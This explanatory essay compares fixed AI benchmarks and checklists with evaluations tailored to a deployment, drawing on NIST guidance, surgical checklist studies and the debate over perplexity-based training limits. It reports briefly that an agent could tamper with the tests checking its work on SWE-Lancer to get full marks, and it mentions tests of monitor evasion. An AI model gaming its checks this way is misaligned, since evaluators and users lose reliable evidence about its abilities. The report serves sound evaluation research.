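# Flexible, context-aware evaluation of AI systems compared with fixed checklists

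## What can be fixed and what can vary in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a planned collection of evidence about how an AI system behaves, meant to help people decide whether to release a model, buy it, permit it or rely on its answers. Evaluators can run the same tests with the same criteria on every system, wherever people will use it, or they can design the evaluation for a particular setting, group of users and task. Many evaluations combine the two approaches.

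*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of recommended practice and found that they used "evaluation" to mean anything from a narrow protocol for measuring performance to an assessment of systemic risk. The recommendations depended heavily on which meaning a study used.

### Who relies on evaluations

Developers use test results to decide where to put money and further training. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that if a test misses the ability developers care about, the extra training may amount to teaching to the test. Regulators use test results too. The same paper cites Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk, and a high classification brings the developer many more obligations.

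Buyers often read evaluations that someone else ran. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. The public mostly learns about results from company announcements. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, then announce that the models can "reason" or "understand".

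A developer comparing this week's model with last week's needs a test that has not changed, while a buyer needs to know how the product will do with the buyer's own staff and customers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose anything else. One of its examples is hiring software. A company may want a system that overlooks few strong applicants, or one that lets few weak applicants through, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

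### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many systems to compare their scores. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school math word problems, and a model's short answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show how a task (word problems) and a metric (exact match) together stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which nobody can observe directly.

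A fixed checklist is a set of tests or requirements that is the same for every AI system, whatever its use. A city government using one would require the same bias test, security scan and privacy statement for every chatbot it buys, whether the chatbot answers questions about parking or child protection.

In a tailored evaluation, the evaluator chooses the aims, tasks, scoring or thresholds for one deployment. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* describes a chatbot that gives prescribing advice from one hospital's antibiotic guidelines. Researchers tested it on simulated cases and on real questions from infection specialists. They found its recommendations accurate, but it made clinically important errors, and they did not consider it safe for routine use.

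A context-aware evaluation starts from the deployment context, meaning the users, goals, tasks, resources and organisational setting. A pharmacist with a reference work at hand and a patient at home may ask the same model the same question about a drug interaction, but they are using it in different contexts.

A construct is the quality an evaluator sets out to measure, such as reliability or medical helpfulness. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct.

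Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, for a stated use. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking. Because the same score can support one claim better than another, most measurement theorists attach validity to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test.

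*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in describing two main ways validity can fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, as when a test of medical helpfulness has no questions from frightened or confused patients. The score can also depend on something other than the construct, as when a model knows the answer but loses the mark for putting it in the wrong format.

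Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 existing benchmarks. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score reflects what the benchmark is meant to measure. Even a remark that the tasks came from real programming work could count as evidence, so the figure is compatible with the harsher conclusion of *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated. If so, anyone who checks a new benchmark against an established one may be checking it against something invalid.

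A test is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result. If a chatbot answers the same 200 questions on Monday and again on Friday and scores 81% and 80%, the test looks reliable. Reliability is harder to achieve with language models because their outputs vary somewhat even with the randomness setting at zero, and the International Network advises running several trials per question. Reliability is also not enough, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

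Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the systems and not the way evaluators tested them. If one team tests model A with a drug database attached and another team tests model B without one, a ten-point gap in their scores may be due to the database.

### Five parts of an evaluation

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* argues that valid measurement requires specifying the concept, the context and the metric. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide evaluations into more parts, with separate entries for the objective, the task, the system and its operating conditions, the inputs, the criteria, the metric and the analysis. Five parts matter for the choice between fixed and flexible evaluation: the aim, the tasks, the harness, the scoring criteria and the passing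 threshold. An evaluator can hold any one of them constant across systems and let another vary.

An evaluation's aim consists of the construct it measures and the decision its result will inform. This aim can stay fixed while the tasks change. *Just aware enough*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating awareness in artificial systems, keeps the abilities under test constant and adapts the tasks to what each system can perceive and do. The method comes from research on animal minds, where experimenters have adapted the same tasks, such as pulling a string or waiting for a delayed reward, for species with very different bodies.

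Tasks are the questions or jobs the system faces. An evaluator can take them from a fixed set or collect them from the system's deployment. Most fixed sets don't closely resemble daily work. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones.

The harness is the software, tools and prompts through which the evaluator runs the model. Its setup determines whether the test is run on the bare model or the finished product, which plug-ins are available, and how much text the model may produce before it must answer. The International Network's guidance bases these choices on the aim of the evaluation. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant if they want to know how a particular prompt performs. To find out the most a model can do, they may adjust the prompt to suit that model, since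 a badly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. However, they must make these adjustments using different test items from those used for the final result. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, without looking at the final items beforehand.

Scoring criteria, also called a rubric, are the written statements against which a grader judges an output. The Network insists on the same criteria and graders for every system in a comparison. *AdaRubric* (2026) objects to grading every task on helpfulness, fluency and safety, and has a language model write new criteria for each task. For a task that chains together several software services, the criteria might be whether the system picked the right service, filled in the right parameters and recovered from errors. This approach can be compatible with the Network's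 position because the criteria vary by task, not by system, so two systems that attempt the same task can still be graded on the same rubric.

The last element is the passing threshold, the result that counts as good enough. It can vary while everything else stays fixed. For example, every candidate for a language exam may sit the same paper, but a university and a medical regulator can require different marks.

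The five parts are separable but connected. A new aim usually requires new tasks, and new tasks often need new scoring criteria. The dependence is weaker in the other direction. For example, evaluators can raise a threshold or attach a drug database without changing the questions.

### Matters of degree

When the parts of an evaluation are considered separately, "fixed" and "flexible" are two ends of a range, and a single agency can work at both. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a NIST programme that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance. A month later, in August 2026, NIST published a draft of a very different approach, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents as a four-stage method for building customised assessments.

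Such a framework fixes the process but leaves the content open. NIST took this approach in an earlier outline for an international standard on AI testing. Because methods were changing so fast, the standard would guide people in designing their own tests rather than prescribe particular ones. A rule can also fix the required quality of the evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal validity and external validity, which means that results carry over from test conditions to real ones. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has a set form but leaves the choice of tests open.

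A proposal from medicine sits near the middle of the range. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has no force as guidance. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarises it in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Devices would be benchmarked on clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and then go through clinical confirmation. How much confirmation they need would depend on their intended use and risk, and could range from a check against past patient inputs to a prospective clinical study. Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, because patients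 may be less able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### An illustration: a chatbot for questions about medicines

In this hypothetical example, a hospital group wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines after they go home, such as what to do about a missed dose, whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol, or whether a rash is a reason to worry. *Development and preliminary evaluation of a WhatsApp-based drug information chatbot* (Xu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar product for patients in Hong Kong with high blood pressure, blood fats or blood sugar.

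With a fixed checklist, the group would test the chatbot with the same list used for every other health chatbot, whether it serves patients, nurses or billing clerks. The list might contain 1,000 multiple-choice questions on pharmacology with a pass mark of 85%, a standard set of harmful requests that the chatbot must refuse, a test for differences in its answers to men and women, and a security scan. The group would run every item with the prescribed prompts and settings. Another hospital could run the same list on a rival product and compare the results.

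A tailored evaluation would begin with the group's own patients and the decision it faces. Staff would collect real questions that patients have asked the pharmacy telephone line, in the languages those patients speak, and leave in the misspellings and missing details. They would test the finished product, connected to the group's own medicine leaflets. Pharmacists would write criteria for scoring whether the answer is correct, whether a patient could follow it, and whether the chatbot sends people to a doctor when, and only when, it should. The threshold might be no missed emergency in 300 urgent test cases. If the cases are independent and representative, that result would rule out a true miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Before launch, the group might add a shadow period of the kind that Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems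 in “the Wild”*. The chatbot would draft answers for evaluators to study while staff continued to answer patients.

### Four points of dispute

Supporters of fixed tests, of tailored evaluations and of structured arguments disagree on four questions, all of which the hospital group would face.

1. Does the deployment context change the verdict? The group could pay for a tailored evaluation and end up choosing the same chatbot that the checklist favoured, or it could end up rejecting it.
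2. Which kind of evaluation is easier to game? A vendor can train a model for a test it knows in advance, and a hospital or vendor that designs its own test can design one the chatbot will pass.
3. Do results stay comparable when the tests differ? A second hospital group with other patients, other questions and another threshold may want to know whether its chatbot is the safer one.
4. How can an evaluator justify a change of method, and how can anyone audit it, that is, check from outside that the evaluation was sound and supports its conclusion? If the pharmacists drop 40 questions halfway through because they now think them unfair, an auditor needs some way to tell a correction from a convenience.

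## The case for fixed tests and checklists

Supporters of fixed tests argue that common tests allow comparison, a checklist guarantees minimum coverage, rules set in advance limit self-serving choices, and outsiders can easily verify a checklist. Most of the numerical evidence for these arguments comes from surgery and psychology, so its relevance depends largely on how closely those fields resemble AI testing.

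### Common tests allow comparison

The argument for fixed tests starts with people who have to choose between AI systems or want to track progress from year to year. They need comparable results, but developers who test their own models have little reason to match a rival's test conditions, so someone else has to set common ones.

A fixed test makes it possible to compare models released years apart because the questions stay the same. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. However, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results.

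Keeping the questions the same is also not enough, because companies change the tools, the number of trials and the set of tasks between releases. In May 2026 a researcher who had written OpenAI's analysis of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, proposed that third-party auditors run the evaluations. A company would submit a near-final model at least a week before deployment and name the evaluations it wanted. The auditor would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company thought its model needed particular tools, the auditor would also run the evaluations with those tools and report both results.

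Suppose model A scores 60% with the standard tools and 75% with its maker's own, while model B scores 65% and 70%. B is ahead with the standard tools, but a customer who will use each vendor's own tools may be better off with A. Publishing both scores for each model doesn't settle which is better, but it shows that the makers' tools add 15 points to A's score and only five to B's. Nobody could learn that from the companies' preferred figures alone.

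The auditors would ideally be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and the companies would have no board seats. Auditors could also run one company's private tests on its rivals' models without sharing the questions. However, the company would still pick the evaluations under this proposal, so it could leave out any on which it expects to do badly. A compulsory core list of evaluations would prevent this.

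The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings help sell cars. At first they attacked the programme, saying the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. All cars tested at a given time face the same tests, but Euro NCAP has revised the tests many times as cars have improved. It documents the changes and marks ratings from different eras as incomparable.

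The analogy works well for how testing is organised but less well for what is tested. A head-on collision is much the same for a family as for a taxi driver, but a chatbot can get very different questions in a pharmacy than in a law firm. AI models also change faster than cars. If auditors revised their tests every few months, each version would cover only a handful of models, and auditors would have to retest older ones to keep any record of progress. As a partial solution, the May proposal suggests that, until third parties are ready, companies agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and jointly publish results for current and retired models.

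### A list guarantees minimum coverage

Some failures matter in almost every deployment. A hospital chatbot and a bank chatbot can both leak private data, for example. Evaluators who know about such failures can still skip the test for them when they are busy or a launch is close. If the test is on a required list, someone will notice that it was skipped. Supporters conclude that a list sets a minimum standard for evaluation, which matters most where the evaluators are least skilled.

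The best-known evidence comes from operating theatres. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through some items aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient left the room. The items included confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

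The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) later examined the adoption of checklists across a whole province. It compared 109,341 procedures in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted mortality within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a near-halving like the one in the eight hospitals.

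The results may have differed because of how hospitals introduced the checklist. Local teams at the eight hospitals trained staff and collected data. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and they reported almost universal use, but a nurse can tick "team introductions" whether or not anyone listened. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

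Only part of this carries over to AI. A surgical checklist protects patients directly by making a team do things such as give an antibiotic on time, whereas an evaluation checklist produces a test result that protects nobody unless someone acts on it. Ontario's experience is probably the better guide for a regulator, because a regulator would also impose a list on many organisations at once and depend largely on their own reports.

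More direct evidence comes from AI, although it concerns the quality of tests rather than the safety of systems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Builders use one group of items to check whether an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test, and another to check whether the scoring rule correctly recognises success. The remaining items cover reporting, including whether the builders disclose known flaws.

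The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found serious errors. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, contained requests that an agent should refuse, and it counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could tamper with the tests that checked its work and get full marks without completing any job. The researchers estimated that such errors can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. When they used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they cut its overestimate of performance by 33%.

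A short list of questions exposed real errors in tests that developers were using. But the researchers did not compare the checklist with anything, and equally expert reviewers with the same amount of time and no list might have found the same faults. The result also complicates the case for common tests, because the faulty benchmarks were fixed tests, and the same mistakes affected everyone who used them. However, one published correction could repair a shared test for all its users, which would not happen with separate private evaluations.

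The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is a fixed list for judging tests with quite different contents. It therefore supports common quality requirements for evaluations more than it supports asking every system the same questions. Under such requirements, the hospital group from the earlier example could write its own patient questions but would still have to show that a chatbot that never answers would fail.

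### Rules set in advance limit self-serving choices

People who run an evaluation often want a particular result. A vendor wants to sell, and a hospital manager who has already announced a chatbot wants to launch it. Designing a test involves many choices, such as which questions to drop as unfair or how many attempts to allow, and an evaluator can usually defend several options. An evaluator who sees the results first can pick the option that gives the desired answer without lying. They can't do this if another party fixes the choices beforehand.

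Letting a vendor choose among versions of a test can make an inadequate chatbot more likely to pass. Suppose the chatbot has a 10% chance of passing any one version by luck, and the vendor can choose among five defensible versions. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real versions would share many questions, so the chance would be lower, but still above 10%.

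Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider how to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would agree on and that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They reject the simplest option, counting everything an AI company does, because they think companies should stay free to use their remaining computing power on safety, even though this makes the definition more complicated. When in doubt, though, they would rather count a harmless activity than miss a relevant one. Anyone writing a fixed list for AI systems faces a similar choice, since each exception makes the list fairer but also lets people argue that the exception applies to them.

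Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether experts predict better by weighing the evidence themselves or by putting it into a formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, such as diagnoses and criminal reoffending. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%, with the two about equal in the rest. Formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were more experienced.

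A later meta-analysis of hiring and admissions, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013), found a larger difference. Predictions made by combining information about job applicants with a formula had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined the same kinds of information by overall judgement.

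The studies do not prove that fixed AI tests beat expert evaluators. They mostly compared ways of *combining* evidence that both sides already had, and did not test whether everyone should gather the same evidence. Researchers could also check each prediction against an outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed, and fit their formulas to hundreds of past cases. Nobody has a comparable record of AI deployments with their test results and the harm that followed, and models change so quickly that a formula based on last year's systems may not suit this year's.

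Even so, the finding supports a narrower rule that a tailored evaluation could adopt. The hospital's pharmacists could choose their own questions, then write down before testing how they will weight accuracy, clarity and urgent referrals, and what total score counts as a pass. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this line of research, allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Experts tend to see such exceptions too often, so a sensible rule would make them record each one and the reason for it.

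### A list is cheap to verify

Developers have more money, staff and access to their models than the outsiders who check them, so outsiders can check only a small part of what a developer does. They can check more if they already know the procedure. An auditor who has learned one protocol can apply it to 50 hospital chatbots, but an auditor checking 50 tailored evaluations must first understand the aims, questions and thresholds of each one.

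In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised testing tools because AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. His example of good checking is mathematics, where an OpenAI system solved ten open problems and supplied proofs that anyone can download and verify by computer within minutes. Engineering, biotechnology and defence have no equally good way to check AI's work.

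Taylor wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, to publish a set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. It would begin with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, because NIST already has expert communities in those areas. Federal agencies would then ask vendors for evidence from the public tests, including what the tests checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the results were. The precedent is FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption products. NIST has validated products against it since 1995, and Taylor credits the validation programme with creating the market for trustworthy encryption products.

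Publishing a test may help a developer or an adversary get around it. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the security of a public algorithm depends on a secret key, while a developer can train a model on the answers to published exam questions. The closest equivalent is to publish the method and withhold the questions. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation takes a step in this direction by grading models on exclusive data, as Kelley reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

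Taylor does not expect good tests to be cheap, though checking the paperwork may be. He compares current practice to a chip factory that tests only finished wafers, and so learns that a wafer failed but not which step ruined it. He wants government engineers to work alongside the developers' own teams and measure at each stage. The federal effort of 2023 lacked the money and access to do this. Supporters of common tests disagree about who should pay for them. Taylor rejects a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies, because it would leave the measuring inside the institutions being measured. The May 2026 proposal would allow company funding as long as no single funder became indispensable.

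### A single yardstick for the most capable models

In November 2026 OpenAI offered something close to the purest possible fixed test, a single number for every advanced model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Training first teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average loss over N tokens is

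L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and, with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

Pachocki chose this measure because he thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, including abilities that nobody is testing for yet. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68–0.70. Under his plan, developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The plan draws on several of the arguments for fixed tests. Every company would use the same measure and would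 know the limit before finding out whether it was inconvenient.

Comparing companies takes more than applying the formula. As Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference in this example. The companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI measured its series on computer code that it had kept out of training, according to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares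 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more basic objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

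| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a higher loss does not show that it is weak. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training.

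凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the other two drawbacks. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so stay within the limit at almost no cost. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people have a reason to manipulate it. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

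The objection about manipulation is weaker than the one about reinforcement learning. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage its loss on a particular text, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate. Inspectors with access to the training process might also catch sabotage. Inspection would not resolve the reinforcement learning objection, because pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later.

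Kaplan still supports common measures. According to Faisal, he would track a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. Anthropic had already published related figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

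His alternative covers more of what makes a model dangerous, but it gives up some of the advantages of a single number. Companies would have to agree on the benchmarks in the capability index and on the harness for running them. An auditor would find it harder to establish how well a model can evade monitoring than to recompute an average loss. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so the two scientists' positions are closer than they appear in the argument over loss. Both want limits that companies agree on in advance, and both would need a rule for cases in which the measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. The most cautious rule would stop a company at whichever limit it reached first, so it would gain nothing by making only one of the numbers look better.

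## The case for building the evaluation around the deployment

Common limits of this kind suit a model that may end up anywhere. A hospital group choosing a chatbot for its own patients has a narrower question, and supporters of tailored evaluation think it needs a test built around that question. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result supports a decision only for a stated use.
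2. Uses differ in who the users are, what a mistake costs and how systems fail.
3. So no single list of tests can be valid for every use.

### The argument from intended use

The first premise follows from the usual meaning of validity, and the engineering distinction between verification and validation also supports it. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on AI testing, defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A software company can verify a medical chatbot against a client's written specification without meeting a patient, but to validate it, someone has to know who will use it, where and for what. A fixed checklist works like a specification, so passing one is closer to verification than to validation.

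Organisations can easily overstate what their tests cover when they report results. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) imagine a vendor claiming that its system shows the least bias and hallucination in clinical patient care, when nearly all the tests dealt with electronic medical records. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, in its draft guidance on benchmarks, advises organisations against extending results in this way. NIST has not settled when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods, and it asked commenters on the draft for their views (NIST, 2026).

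*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) illustrates the second premise with a reported "11% hallucination rate". A manager can't tell from this figure what it is 11% of, for whom, or under which conditions. An invented drug interaction is a nuisance to a pharmacist who will look it up anyway, but it may frighten a patient into stopping a medicine. Schwartz and Waters also describe safety filters that look for words such as "self-harm" and so treat a public health campaign like a person in crisis. A test of accuracy alone would also pass a public-service chatbot that gives accurate information in a format people with disabilities can't use.

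No single party knows enough to write a complete checklist. NIST observes that a model's developer rarely knows what resellers and customers will do with it, while customers know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight.

The conclusion is still stronger than the premises allow. Two uses can differ in ways that don't affect how well the system does, and then one list would work for both. How often this happens is an empirical question. Even where the differences matter, the premises show only that a common list is not enough, and it may still be a useful minimum. The argument does show that anyone who relies on a common test for a particular deployment must give some reason to think the test resembles that deployment.

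### When no test in advance is enough

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman go further, arguing that for many uses of language models no test before deployment can justify confidence, which would include tailored tests. Both are at Harvard, where Doshi-Velez works on AI and Glassman on how people interact with computers. Their paper went to NIST with a comment from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), which added that many popular models make more errors in other languages than in English.

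Doshi-Velez and Glassman give two reasons. One is the range of inputs and outputs that language models handle. People ask these models to summarise court files, meeting minutes, course feedback and patient records, and the two researchers do not believe anyone can describe the likely inputs well enough to draw a meaningful sample. Narrower systems are easier to test. Someone who wants to use a digit-reading system in a new country can test it on digits from that country, and developers of older news-summarising software could compare its output with large collections of human-written summaries.

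Their other reason is that the right answer often depends on the reader. One clinician may use a summary of a patient's history to identify chronic conditions, and another may use it to check whether a new treatment could cause harm. The same summary can be good enough for the first clinician but not for the second.

They conclude from this that people should doubt a model that does badly in advance tests, but still can't be confident in one that does well. This is too strong as a general rule, because a good result on a representative sample is a reason for confidence. It holds only where nobody can say what a representative sample would be, which is their first reason.

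Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose helping users check each output as they work. Email programs already do this when they tag a message as possible spam and leave the decision to the reader. Search engines that correct a spelling show the corrected query and offer the original. Summaries are harder to check because readers can't see what is missing, although they can skip irrelevant sentences. A doctor who uses a summary to look for drug interactions may harm a patient if it omits a drug. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest software that groups the omitted material for the reader to browse or summarizes it separately. They admit that the second summary could also be confidently wrong.

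The paper contains arguments and design ideas but no experiment, so it does not show how many errors users would catch. Checking also takes time. Schwartz and Waters point out that if staff must verify a correct answer at length, a gain in efficiency can become a burden. The remedy also suits some users much better than others. A doctor with the full record open can look for a missing drug, but a patient at home has no way to notice that an answer lacks a warning, and so depends on someone having tested the chatbot beforehand.

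Doshi-Velez and Glassman concede that they can imagine enough testing and redesign to justify trust in a narrow and repetitive use, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines from one hospital group's leaflets is probably a similar case. The case for tailored tests is therefore strongest when a deployment is narrow enough to sample, and broader uses have to rely more on checking by users.

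### The objection that every evaluation becomes a one-off

If every deployment has its own evaluation, each evaluator has to start from scratch. One hospital's pharmacists write scoring criteria, the next hospital's pharmacists write new ones, and nobody can pool the results. Hollek and colleagues, who support tailored evaluation, accept that having human experts design a new evaluation each time can cost too much, and that full automation risks missing the context that made the evaluation worth doing.

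The usual reply is that the process can be standard while the content varies. NIST's outline would fix the vocabulary, the order of the work and the contents of the report. An organisation would set its objectives with input from interested parties, derive requirements from them, and only then pick its methods. A mistake in an early step affects every later one. If a company defines security as covering only the model, for instance, its findings will leave out the surrounding infrastructure, however well it runs the tests.

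The reporting duties are the most demanding part. Evaluators would explain what they could and could not measure, how certain and general the results are, which features of the setting affected them, and why they prioritized one objective over another. They would also explain how well the results are likely to hold as the system and its surroundings change.

Evaluators still face hard choices when they follow a standard process. For example, they can break user satisfaction into narrow measures that software can count, or leave it broad and survey users. According to NIST, narrower concepts may give more reliable results but reveal less about the system, which weakens validity, while broader ones can cost more and give less precise answers. NIST adds that evaluators may never be able to settle some heavily debated objectives, such as certain questions about ethical behaviour.

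Industry groups responded by asking for more fixed content. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected that NIST had put adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, in an appendix of optional methods. It wanted such testing to be a core step for high-risk systems. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by leading AI developers, asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. TechNet's request repeats the argument for minimum coverage, since an organisation can follow every step of a standard that only describes a process without ever trying to make its own system fail.

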